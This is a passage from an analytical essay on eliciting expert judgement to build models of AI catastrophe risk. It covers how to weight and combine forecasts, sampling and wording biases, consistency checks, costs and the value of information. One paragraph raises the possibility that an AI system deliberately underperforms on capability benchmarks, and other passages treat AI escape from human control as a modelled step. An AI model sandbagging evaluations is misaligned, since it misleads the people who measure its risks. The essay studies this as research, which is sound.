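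Nobody can check those forecasts until 2100 either. The weighting assumes that scientists who are well calibrated about measurements of ice today are also better judges of its future, which is plausible because both depend on understanding the same ice. Test questions with a similar connection to AI catastrophe are hard to find. An analyst could ask for next year's benchmark scores, but someone might predict these well without knowing whether governments could stop an AI system that was gaining power. Near misses might serve as substitutes, but Jackson and colleagues point out that they are poorly documented.

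Short-range questions may also fail to distinguish between the people whose disagreement matters most. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, events before 2030 explained little of the gap between the two sides. If both sides make similar forecasts for this decade, they will receive similar weights, and the weighting will do little to resolve their disagreement about what will happen this century.

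Cooke's method could also lose part of the model's structure. An expert whose ranges are too narrow may be the only one to have noticed a particular route to catastrophe, and a weight near zero would remove that route along with the bad numbers. For AI, test questions seem more useful as practice than as a basis for weights. SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises before they began, and an analyst could use the results of such exercises to show experts that their ranges are too narrow without reducing anyone's weight.

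### One percent and fifty percent

Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it a 50% chance. The simple average is 25.5%. The geometric mean of odds, which Bates preferred, combines odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 1 into odds of about 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. The table shows how the result under each rule changes when one expert's estimate becomes more extreme, and when both experts see evidence that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

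| | Expert one | Expert two | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 1% | 50% | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| Expert one is more extreme | 0.01% | 50% | 25.0% | 1.0% |
| Both learn the new evidence | 3.9% | 80% | 41.9% | 28.7% |

The second row shows the main weakness of the geometric mean. Few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, yet the difference cuts the combined estimate by a factor of nine. A single answer of zero would reduce the combined estimate to zero, whatever the others answered.

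Its main attraction, shown in the third row, is that experts' estimates can be combined before or after updating on new evidence with the same result. An analyst who combined them first and then applied the evidence to the 9.1% would also get 28.7%. With the simple average, the order matters, because applying the evidence to 25.5% gives 57.8% instead of 41.9%. This inconsistency disappears if the analyst also gives more weight to the expert who considered the evidence more likely. Suppose the evidence has an 80% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance otherwise. The first expert would have given it a 20.6% chance of appearing and the second a 50% chance, so the second expert's weight should rise from 50% to about 71%. The average of the updated estimates is then also 57.8%.

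The better rule depends on why the experts disagree. If they share a model and differ only because each has made random errors in judging the odds, the geometric mean is a sensible way to cancel the errors. If they have different models and the analyst thinks each is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is half of 1% plus half of 50%, which is the simple average. Experts on AI catastrophe mostly seem to disagree because they have different models, so the simple average is the better default, with the individual estimates shown beside it. For some decisions the choice of rule won't matter. For example, a safety measure that is justified whenever the risk is above 5% is justified under either rule.

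### Why each expert's model should stay whole

The analyst also has to decide whether to combine the experts' answers at each step or only their overall probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if someone deploys a dangerous AI system and it then escapes human control. Expert A thinks deployment is very likely but that humans will probably keep control of the system. Expert B thinks companies probably won't deploy such a system, but that nobody could control it if they did.

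| | Deployment | Escape, if deployed | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Expert B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Average of each step, then multiply | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Multiply for each expert, then average | | | 9% |

The experts agree that the risk is 9%, but averaging step by step gives 25%, a figure that neither of them would accept. The cause is a general rule of averages:

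average of (x × y) = (average of x) × (average of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance is negative when experts who give a high figure for one step tend to give a low one for the other. Here it is minus 16 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 25% to 9%. In Bates's survey the covariance was positive, so mixing people's answers lowered the estimate instead. An analyst therefore can't assume that mixing answers overstates the risk.

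Some readers will want a single figure for each step, and the analyst can supply one that is consistent with the total. The panel's average probability is 50% for deployment and 9% for catastrophe, so its probability of escape given deployment should be 9/50, or 18%. This is much closer to Expert A's 10% than to Expert B's 90% because Expert A was far more confident that deployment would happen. Deployment would therefore be evidence for Expert A's view of the world.

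The safest procedure is to calculate each expert's model from beginning to end, including the effect of any policy under discussion, and combine only the results. SaferAI's simulation follows this principle by drawing all its values from one expert at a time. This precaution matters more when the steps are divided more finely. Murray and colleagues note that experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different mechanism, so their combined answers may not describe a coherent sequence of events.

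Keeping each expert's model whole requires every expert to answer every question, but few people know both how engineers train AI systems and how governments respond to emergencies. If specialists have to estimate different steps, those estimating later steps should at least read how the others expect the earlier steps to happen. A political scientist would then estimate the government's response to the same accident that the engineer had in mind.

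### Averaging over rival structures

The same principle applies when experts disagree about the diagram itself. The analyst calculates the risk under each structure, using numbers from experts who accept it, then takes a weighted average of the results. In Bayesian model averaging, each weight is the probability that the structure is correct, updated as evidence arrives.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one structure gives a 2% chance of catastrophe and another gives 20%, and that the analyst considers them equally likely to be right. The average is 11%. The first structure gives a 10% chance of a serious loss-of-control incident by 2030 and the second gives 60%. If the incident happens, the second structure becomes six times as likely as the first, and the average rises to 17.4%. If 2030 passes without an incident, the average falls to 7.5%. (For simplicity, the incident here changes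 only the weights and not the risk within each structure.)

This is a good reason to include events that people can observe within a few years, even if they add little to the total. Structures that make the same predictions until the catastrophe itself will keep the weights the analyst first gave them.

Those first weights should not depend on how many people have published each structure. Ten of the eleven models that Bates found used Carlsmith's steps, so weighting every model equally would have given those steps ten-elevenths of the total weight. It is better to divide the weight between structures first, then between the sets of numbers for each structure.

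It may also be better not to average the structures' estimates. Jackson and colleagues argue that enforcing a limit on risk may require conservative assumptions and upper estimates, while rough or low estimates can be good enough for choosing which safeguards to build first. A regulator who will not accept a risk above 10% may want to know that one credible structure gives 20%, even if the weighted average is 8%.

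Cyberattacks would be a good subject for comparing structures, because two approaches already exist. SaferAI's models follow an attack step by step and assume that defences stay as they are. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network that represents the balance between attack and defence more broadly and includes defensive measures as separate events. If the two approaches produced very different results for the same question, the analyst would have reason to ask experts how quickly defenders are likely to adapt.

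Averaging cannot correct a mistake that all the structures share. SaferAI's models all rely on benchmark scores to measure what an AI system can do. If testers fail to bring out a system's full abilities, or the system deliberately performs badly, every model will understate the risk. Murray and colleagues suggest adding this possibility to the models as a common cause, and expect it to outweigh every other number in them.

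## What makes the results of expert interviews misleading?

Experts can share a mistake just as models can, especially if they know one another. McCaslin and colleagues looked for a range of views, but they recruited by snowball sampling, in which each contact suggests more names. The first names came from the project's funders and the researchers' networks. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The median expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a much larger exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, put this risk at 3%.

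### Who gets interviewed

The team added three superforecasters for balance, but this only partly solved the problem. Everyone who later rated the questions was either an expert worried about AI or a superforecaster who wasn't. When the two groups disagreed, nobody could tell whether the cause was their view of the risk, their training or their skill at forecasting. Sceptical AI researchers would have made a better comparison, but they are harder to recruit, presumably because few people want to spend an hour on a danger they think is exaggerated. Surveys have the same difficulty. Only 17% of the machine-learning researchers contacted for AI Impacts' 2022 survey responded.

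FAR AI's interviews, by contrast, included no one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares's organisation and one of the most pessimistic in the field. Euan McLean approached several people there, but none was available. Many of the people McLean did interview criticised MIRI, and its replies are largely missing.

Even a random sample of 17 experts has about a 17% chance (0.9¹⁷) of missing a view that one expert in ten holds. For a risk model, a missing view can matter more than a skewed average, because an analyst can correct the average by reweighting it but can't recover a route to catastrophe that nobody mentioned. The analyst can at least list the groups missing from the sample and read what they have published, such as Soares's comments on Carlsmith's report, but reading doesn't allow follow-up questions.

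Experts who have read the same reports and talked to the same colleagues also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n experts is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), 21 experts are worth three independent ones, and 100 experts are worth only 3.3.

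The 2022 tournament had both kinds of error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers are now known. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, because individual errors partly cancelled out. But most participants underestimated AI progress, and combining their forecasts could not remove an error so widely shared. On four tests of AI ability, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems later achieved, and superforecasters gave 9.7%.

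The interviewer can ask where each belief came from and whether the expert has seen evidence for it first-hand. If five experts got the idea for a route to catastrophe from the same report, the analyst should count them as one source. People often forget where they picked up an idea, so asking will reveal only some of the overlap. Adding one person from outside the experts' network will probably help more than adding five from inside it.

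### Different questions under the same words

McLean found that interviewees often answered subtly different versions of the same question. The same thing happened in *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, the study of two flame retardants, where the experts had different ideas of what counted as a policy action and warned that misreadings of the questionnaires might have affected the results. They also would have liked a box for "I don't know" or "out of my expertise", which they considered very different from answering with low confidence.

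Vague words make interview results more misleading. Two experts may agree that a catastrophe is "unlikely" when one means a 20% chance and the other means 0.1%. M. Granger Morgan considers purely verbal descriptions of uncertainty inadequate in his 2014 review, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*.

The usual remedy is a precise definition, but this can change the question's meaning. One of McCaslin and colleagues' experts referred to an AI system "as defined by Carlsmith". The question writers needed something they could check, so they asked whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed. Someone could be sure that the system will exist and still doubt that Carlsmith will say so. It is safer to keep the expert's original words beside the final question, and to ask the expert for one example that barely meets the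 definition and one that narrowly misses it.

### A percentage that was not a probability

A similar substitution caused a public dispute in November 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute had begun a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which included a question describing slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but it had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, in 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

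Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to choose "rapid" if it doesn't. The expected share choosing "rapid" is 26% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), which is the best answer under the survey's scoring rule. But the most likely share is 10%, and an expert who misreads the question as asking how likely rapid progress is will answer 20%. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell which of these the expert meant.

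After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The corrected sentence is accurate, but it doesn't show what question the respondents thought they were answering. The question was more than three pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

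The institute worded the question indirectly so that forecasts could be scored objectively. People in 2030 may disagree about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes. One of the institute's researchers also argued that the problem had little effect on the results, because each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. Both points are fair, but someone building a risk model needs the probability itself, and should ask for it directly before asking any version that can be scored. Asking both questions makes the survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers.

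Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, and that respondents could not choose anything slower. One critic thought AI was very unlikely to reach that level by 2030, while one of the report's authors said some people thought it already had. Those people disagreed about what AI can do now, as well as about how it will progress. An interviewer could take a minute to ask what the expert thinks AI can do today.

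The format of a question can have an even larger effect than its wording. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the institute surveyed 912 American college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. It later asked people from the same sample to give the chance as "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000). The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

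The second survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered more. Percentages may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, and a list of very rare events may draw them towards tiny ones. Experts who have already thought about their estimate are probably less suggestible, but even a thousandth of this effect would change an estimate by a factor of 600. An interviewer can ask for the number in both formats and show the expert any mismatch. The expert will then settle on a figure they are willing to defend, which reflects their opinion more accurately, though the opinion may still be wrong.

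### Answers that contradict each other

People often give conditional forecasts that imply two events are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, which is impossible. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, and an interviewer can detect it by checking the arithmetic. McCaslin and colleagues report that even their forecasters often struggled at first to avoid it. When the survey's automatic check didn't resolve a contradiction, the team contacted the forecaster and asked for a revision.

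To run the check, the interviewer needs the overall chance of the disaster, the chance of the earlier event, and the chance of the disaster if that event happens. The chance of the disaster if the event does *not* happen is then

(overall chance − chance of event × chance of disaster given event) / (1 − chance of event)

A result below 0% or above 100% means the expert's answers contradict each other. For example, an expert might give the disaster an 8% chance and a serious incident a 40% chance, but say that the incident would raise the chance of disaster to 30%. These answers imply a 12% chance that both happen, which is higher than the 8% chance the expert gave the disaster overall. The table shows three ways to resolve such contradictions.

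| What the expert changes | Overall chance | Chance of incident | Disaster if incident | Disaster if no incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 40% | 30% | −6.7% |
| The overall estimate | 14% | 40% | 30% | 3.3% |
| The chance of the incident | 8% | 20% | 30% | 2.5% |
| The effect of the incident | 8% | 40% | 15% | 3.3% |

Interviewers can also use a shortcut during the conversation. If an event would make the disaster four times as likely, the event itself can't be more than 25% likely. If it would double the chance, the limit is 50%.

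The last column is worth reading back to the expert even when the answers are consistent, because few people think about it unprompted. An expert may find 2.5% far too low and realise that the incident matters less than they had claimed.

Of the three repairs, only changing the overall estimate affects the headline risk, which it nearly doubles, so the interviewer should record the original answers and the reason for the change. A forecast can pass the check and still be inaccurate, since a person's answers can be consistent at 0.25% or at 17%. McCaslin and colleagues note that there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask for conditional forecasts, or on whether people are good at making them.

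### Faults that a questionnaire would hide

Supporters of interviews can fairly reply that misreadings and contradictions are easier to notice in conversation than in a questionnaire, which records the answer to a misread question as an ordinary number. Readers found the problem with the LEAP question by comparing the report's main text with the wording printed near the end. An interviewer who asked one panellist to think aloud might have found it before the survey went out.

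Surveys can recover some of this by asking for reasons. LEAP collected 1.7 million words of written explanation in its first three rounds, and a reader could search them for signs of misunderstanding, but by then it is too late to ask the respondents what they meant.

The defence is much weaker for the other faults, because treating an interview as a conversation doesn't correct a badly chosen sample. Interviewers also introduce problems. Three people conducted all 24 of McCaslin and colleagues' interviews, and two of them did 21, so one interviewer's habits could look like a pattern among the experts. The team promised confidentiality, which may have made people more candid but also prevents outsiders from checking the conversations. Vael Gates dealt with this better by publishing many of the transcripts.

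### Vivid events and distant dates

McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees leaned towards dramatic, improbable events despite the 10% minimum. An expert could meet that minimum by assuming that the previous event in the tree had already happened. If three events in a row each have a 10% chance given the one before, the chance of all three happening is one in a thousand. The team also wondered whether mentioning 10% led people to look for events of about that likelihood when more probable ones would have been more informative. Asking for the overall chance of each event would expose the problem. Raising the threshold might also help, but it would exclude rare events that belong in a model of catastrophe.

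Overconfidence is hard to notice because confident experts sound knowledgeable. Morgan's review treats it as a central problem in elicitation, along with the mental shortcuts people use to judge probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025. If someone gives four independent events a 10% chance each, the implied chance of all four happening is one in ten thousand. However, the four AI tests all depended on the same general progress, so their results may amount to one large surprise counted several times.

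An analyst also cannot assume that everyone is too cautious, because the same participants were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts were therefore less accurate than the superforecasters on hydrogen, although they had been more accurate on AI. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly.

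Forecasts for 2100 extend far beyond the periods covered by most research on forecasting, which are two years or less. McCaslin and colleagues cite one study in which experts' 25-year forecasts were better than simple extrapolation on some types of question, but much worse than their two-year forecasts. Selecting people with good short-range records doesn't solve the problem, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks.

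Long-range estimates may also depend as much on the person giving them as on AI. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a summary of the tournament, people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological threats and nuclear weapons. The cause could be temperament or a reasonable belief that AI makes the other dangers worse. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that people look for confirming evidence more freely when they don't risk being embarrassed by the result soon. An extreme forecast can still be correct. But the same people also overestimated how much long-term risk others saw, so interviewers should not rely on what an expert says colleagues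 would think.

*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends a partial remedy, which is to ask about quantities that the expert might observe directly. A safety engineer can say how often companies cut their tests short, but has a much weaker basis for saying whether humanity would recover from losing control of an AI system. Researchers should measure what they can, and Morgan warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science. The final steps to catastrophe will still be beyond anyone's experience, and the developers of the medical guidance found little empirical evidence for almost any choice of method.

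### More detail, weaker guesses

Interviews tend to produce more detailed models, and detail is persuasive. A story in which companies race, skip their tests and ignore a warning is easier to picture than "AI causes a disaster", but it is less likely, because more things have to happen. Each added step also needs a probability estimate. Suppose a model has six steps, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If the errors are all in the same direction, perhaps because the estimates all came from one pessimistic expert, the product will be wrong by a factor of about 11.

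Dividing a problem into steps helps if the expert knows more about the parts than about the whole. It does harm when the expert has no basis for an estimate and gives numbers because the form requires them. This may have happened in SaferAI's ransomware study, where one expert gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

The interviewer can ask what each number is based on, then merge any neighbouring steps that the expert has no separate knowledge of. Another option is to use broad bands, as in a framework described by Jackson and colleagues, which also records the assumptions behind each risk level. This avoids implying more precision than the assessors have. But bands are harder to combine across a long chain, and two experts with similar estimates can put the same risk in different bands if their estimates fall just either side of a boundary. Leaving out a doubtful step doesn't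 help either, because that amounts to assuming the step is certain.

### Old answers

Interview results can be out of date by the time they are published. McCaslin and colleagues began their project in May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, finished it in October 2023 and published the results in August 2024. One of their questions for 2030 depends on a survey about the work of six AI safety organisations, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed by the time they published the question. McLean usually published interviews one to four months after conducting them, but one took a year.

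An expert's percentages may be out of date after a year, but their reasons for connecting two events probably last longer. For example, the claim that competition makes companies cut back on testing does not depend on which AI system is newest.

An analyst can update an old estimate if the expert also said what it would be given a particular later event. For example, one expert named AI systems helping to develop other AI systems as an event for 2026, and AI companies now routinely use AI this way. If the analyst recorded the expert's estimate given that event, it can replace the original. This assumes the expert would respond to the event as predicted, which nobody has yet tested for AI risk. Dating every answer and contacting the experts again just before publication is more reliable, but they may not reply. McCaslin and colleagues found that experts who were happy to be interviewed were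 much less enthusiastic about the second stage.

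## What does an interview programme cost, and when does it repay the cost?

Experts' time is the most visible cost of an interview programme, but usually one of the smallest. The analyst also has to find the experts, learn enough to ask good questions, turn the answers into diagrams and persuade people to come back for a second session. Researchers in fields that have used expert elicitation for longer have some idea of these costs, though most of their projects collected numbers for an existing model structure.

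### What other fields have paid

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2013) has the fullest set of cost figures. The agency spent between $200,000 and $2 million on each of its past elicitations. Outside estimates for projects with face-to-face interviews range from $100,000 to $1 million. The white paper also compares elicitation with other ways of getting expert opinion.

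| Method | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public comments | 1–3 months | Limited |
| Peer review by letter | 1–4 months | About $25,000 |
| Formal review panel | 4–12 months, after about 8 months to set it up | About $250,000 |
| Expert elicitation | 8 months to 2 years | $250,000 to $2 million |

These methods provide different kinds of information. A reviewer can point out a missing event in a letter for a tenth of the cost of the cheapest elicitation, but the letter won't provide a probability distribution. The prices are also more than a decade old.

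Much of the time passes before anyone interviews an expert. EPA allows two months to define the problem, two to six to break it into parts, two to work out what expertise the project needs, three to five for contracts, and two to five to recruit and vet the experts. Done one after another, these steps would take 11 to 20 months, so a project that finishes in eight must do several at once. EPA's project managers break the problem into parts before the experts arrive. In AI risk, analysts most want help with that step, so some of its two to six months would be spent in interviews rather than saved.

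The nuclear industry has paid the most for expert judgement. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that in NUREG-1150, the US reactor study, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities for five plants over several years. It estimates that an ordinary three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and that experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. Few organisations can afford to repeat such a study when the evidence changes.

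NUREG-1150 is a poor guide to the usual size of a panel, however. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) lists 45 panels with 521 experts in total, or about 12 per panel, and the average panel assessed 82 quantities. Most of the burden in these studies therefore came from the number of questions, and an analyst who wants to save money should probably cut questions before cutting experts.

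Some projects don't need the full procedure. According to guidance from PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, the choice between formal and informal elicitation depends on how much someone will pay for results that outsiders can examine and that stand up to criticism. A regulator who expects a lawsuit may need to pay for such results. A research group looking for gaps in its own model can often accept rougher notes, as long as it doesn't later present them as a formal study.

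### The hours behind AI interviews

For AI projects, hours are easier to count than dollars. McCaslin and colleagues' 24 interviews took about an hour each, but the project lasted 17 months, and a separate team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. If the eight superforecasters spent the suggested 20 minutes on each of the 23 questions in the main survey, they together spent about 61 hours on it, more than twice the total interview time. The project also paid prizes of $1,000 for the most valuable questions.

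McCaslin and colleagues call the high labour cost a primary limitation of their method and recommend it, in this form, only for especially important and well-funded topics. They would now ask for fewer events in each interview and write only one or two forecasting questions from it, which would give 24 to 48 questions from 24 interviews instead of 75. Someone building a risk model can save further work, because most events in a diagram need a clear definition but not the pages of rules that a forecasting contest requires.

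More intensive methods take far more of the participants' time. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration took roughly 1,200 participant hours, if the median participant on each side was typical. SaferAI's nine cybersecurity experts each had to give 100 estimates over two rounds. If each estimate took five minutes, the panel would have spent 75 hours on a single risk model. Five minutes is a guess, and perhaps a low one, because each estimate came with a range and written reasons.

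A workshop saves the analyst a lot of scheduling and note-taking because everyone attends at once, but each expert spends most of the day listening to the others. Jackson and colleagues organised a workshop of 22 experts. If it had lasted six hours (an invented length), it would have taken 132 hours of expert time, compared with 22 for one-hour interviews. EPA also warns that a group seeking consensus may not show the full range of uncertainty. Separate interviews look like the better use of experts' time for finding events that a model lacks. A workshop is more useful once there are rival diagrams to argue about.

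### Who can get the interviews

An interview programme needs experts who will reply as well as money. Bates lacked the standing to get AI experts to talk, whereas McCaslin and colleagues could start from the networks of their researchers and funders. An outsider with the same questions and budget would probably get fewer interviews, and with different people.

Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached took part. At that rate, an analyst would need to approach about 96 people to recruit 20. Experts should be more willing to give a single interview, because SaferAI asked for much more than an hour of their time, but they might also have recognised SaferAI's name. An unknown analyst may recruit more experts by working with a partner they already trust than by offering a higher fee.

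An AI safety researcher who spends three hours on interviews and follow-up questions has three fewer hours for research, even if they volunteer the time. This hardly matters for one project, but several groups have been interviewing the same fairly small community since 2022, and each new request makes the next interview a little harder to get. Publishing transcripts, as Vael Gates did, lets later analysts reuse the interviews.

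EPA treats anyone who takes part in an elicitation as part of the analysis, and therefore ineligible to review it. In a small field, an analyst who interviews every leading expert leaves nobody independent to judge the result. It makes sense to decide at the start which two or three experts to keep back as reviewers.

### A budget for twenty interviews

The budget below is for a project that interviews 20 experts by video call, draws a diagram for each, and contacts them again to ask for probabilities. The hours are assumptions. An analyst costs $100 an hour, including overheads, and an expert's time is counted at $300 an hour, whether or not the project pays for it.

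| Task | Assumption | Analyst hours | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read published models and draft a diagram | Two weeks | 80 | 0 |
| Write the questions and test them | Three trial interviews | 40 | 3 |
| Invite experts | 100 invitations, half an hour each | 50 | 0 |
| Prepare for each interview | 2 hours each | 40 | 0 |
| **Hold the interviews** | **1 hour each** | **20** | **20** |
| Complete notes and draw each diagram | 5 hours each | 100 | 0 |
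| Check the diagram with the expert | 1 analyst hour and half an expert hour each | 20 | 10 |
| Compare the diagrams and build models | Three weeks | 120 | 0 |
| Collect probabilities | 3 analyst hours and 2 expert hours each | 60 | 40 |
| Write up and get outside review | Two and a half weeks, plus reviewers | 100 | 10 |
| Total | | 630 | 83 |

The analyst's time costs $63,000 and the experts' time $24,900, for a total of $87,900. Adding a quarter for delays, software and mistakes brings this to about $110,000. The interview hours account for $8,000, or 9% of the $87,900, so a project that budgets only for them will run out of money before it builds a model.

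This is well below what EPA paid, mainly because the project has no travel, no contractor and little formal training for the experts. EPA accepts that alternatives to face-to-face sessions can save money, but warns that such savings usually weaken controls against bias. The saving is easier to defend when the interviews are meant to find the model's structure than when they collect probabilities that will support a regulation. The 40 expert hours for probabilities are the least certain item, because McCaslin and colleagues found that people were much keener on the interview than on what followed.

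About $37,900 of the cost would be fixed. Each interview would add $2,500, including invitations and follow-up, so cutting the number of interviews from 20 to ten would save only 28%. If the interviews covered only the model's structure and not probabilities, each extra one would cost $1,600.

### What the information is worth to a decision

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, advise analysts to identify the key uncertainties before they start, because measuring an uncertainty may not be worthwhile if it has little effect on the decision. The decision value of information is how much better we expect a decision to turn out if we gather the information first. It differs from the informativeness score of a forecasting question, since an answer can greatly reduce someone's uncertainty without changing what they do.

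Suppose a funder must choose between two safety programmes, and the better choice depends on whether a particular structure, S, is correct. The funder thinks S is 60% likely to be correct. All the payoffs are invented.

| | If S holds (60%) | If S doesn't hold (40%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Option B | 3 | 8 | 5.0 |
| The better option in each case | 10 | 8 | 9.2 |

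Without more information, the funder should choose A and expect 6.8. If the funder could learn for certain whether S holds before choosing, it would choose A if S holds and B if not, and expect 9.2. The difference, 2.4, is the most an interview programme can be worth for telling the funder whether S holds.

Interviews won't give perfect knowledge. EPA stresses that elicitation describes what experts already know and how uncertain they are, and that only new research can remove the uncertainty. Suppose the interviews point to the correct structure 75% of the time, whichever structure that is. They will point to S in 55% of cases (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). S is then 82% likely, and A has an expected payoff of about 8.55. In the other 45% of cases, S is only 33% likely, so the funder should switch to B, which has an expected payoff of 6.33 against 4.67 for A. The average over all cases is 7.55,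 which is 0.75 more than the funder could expect without the interviews.

If the interviews are right only 60% of the time, they add nothing, because the funder will choose A whatever the experts say. Even after the interviews point away from S, S is still 50% likely, and A still beats B by 6.0 to 5.5.

| How often the interviews are right | Choice if they point to S | Choice if they point away from S | Gain |
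|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | A | 0 |
| 75% | A | B | 0.75 |
| 90% | A | B | 1.74 |
| 100% | A | B | 2.4 |

The gain starts at an accuracy of about 64%, but this threshold depends on how sure the funder was to begin with. If S had started at 90%, interviews that were right 75% of the time would leave it at 75% or higher and again be worthless for this choice.

Comparing the gain with the budget requires putting a dollar value on each point. At 75% accuracy, the interviews are worth $750,000 if a point is worth $1 million, nearly seven times their cost of $110,000. If a point is worth $100,000, the interviews are worth $75,000, which is less than they cost. They break even at about $147,000 a point. A foundation dividing a few hundred thousand dollars between two research groups should probably just read the published work and decide.

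The 75% is the weakest part of this calculation, because nobody has measured how often interviews identify the right structure of an AI catastrophe, and nobody can until one of the disputed events happens or clearly fails to happen. An analyst can still calculate how accurate the interviews would need to be to change the choice. If the answer is 90%, the interviews are unlikely to repay their cost.

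The example leaves out two benefits, which may be the more important ones for structure. One is that an interview can reveal an option nobody had considered. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the experts will suggest an option C that has a payoff of 9 whichever structure is right. That adds 0.22 to the expected payoff (10% of the difference between 9 and 6.8), even if the experts say nothing reliable about S.

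An interview can also show an analyst that S is in doubt. The EPA white paper discusses the "expected value of including uncertainty", the gain from planning for several possibilities instead of one. Its example is a trip to the airport, where someone who plans for average traffic may miss the flight. Similarly, an analyst who has only seen S might treat it as certain and recommend A. If the experts persuade the analyst that S is only 40% likely, B has an expected payoff of 6.0 and A of 5.2. Switching to B raises the expected payoff by 0.8, although nobody has found out which structure is right. Every model that Bates found used Carlsmith's six steps, so this kind of mistake seems quite possible in AI risk.

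These gains depend on someone acting on the results. The EPA advises against elicitation when the dispute is more political than technical, or when the people affected won't accept the findings as legitimate. Results can also arrive too late. If a government will settle its policy in six months, a year-long project can only inform the next decision.

### Trillions of dollars, or no difference

Bates made two claims about the value of knowing the risk that seem hard to reconcile. *Dissolving AI Risk* argues for spending far more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, because the answer could save "potentially trillions of dollars" on protective infrastructure that a low-risk world doesn't need. But it also argues that whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 100% hardly matters for cost-effectiveness, because plenty of worthwhile measures remain unfunded at any of those levels.

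They are about different decisions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a catastrophe would do damage equivalent to $100 trillion, and the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. A funder is considering a small research programme, and a group of governments is considering an enormous system of controls.

| | Research programme | System of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 billion | $2 trillion |
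| Share of the risk it removes | 1% | 50% |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 1% | $10 billion | $0.5 trillion |
| Expected benefit if the risk is 10% | $100 billion | $5 trillion |
| Value of knowing which risk is right | Nothing | $0.75 trillion |

The research programme is worth funding whether the risk is 1% or 10%, so learning the risk wouldn't change that decision. The controls are worth building only if the risk is above 4%. Without more information, the governments should build them, because the average risk is 5.5%. But there is a 50% chance that the risk is 1% and the controls waste $1.5 trillion, so learning the risk beforehand is worth half that, or $0.75 trillion. Bates hints at this reconciliation by suggesting that working out whether the risk is 1% or 10% can wait until the cheap and effective measures are fully funded.

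The $0.75 trillion is the value of certainty, and interviews would be worth less. By the same method as before, interviews that are right 75% of the time would be worth about $190 billion here, and those that are right less than two-thirds of the time would be worth nothing. We should be suspicious of the argument that even a one-in-a-million chance of governments acting on the interviews would repay the $110,000, because the same argument would justify almost any project on the subject. The large figure is a good reason for someone to study the level of risk, but whether interviews are the way to do it still depends on their accuracy.

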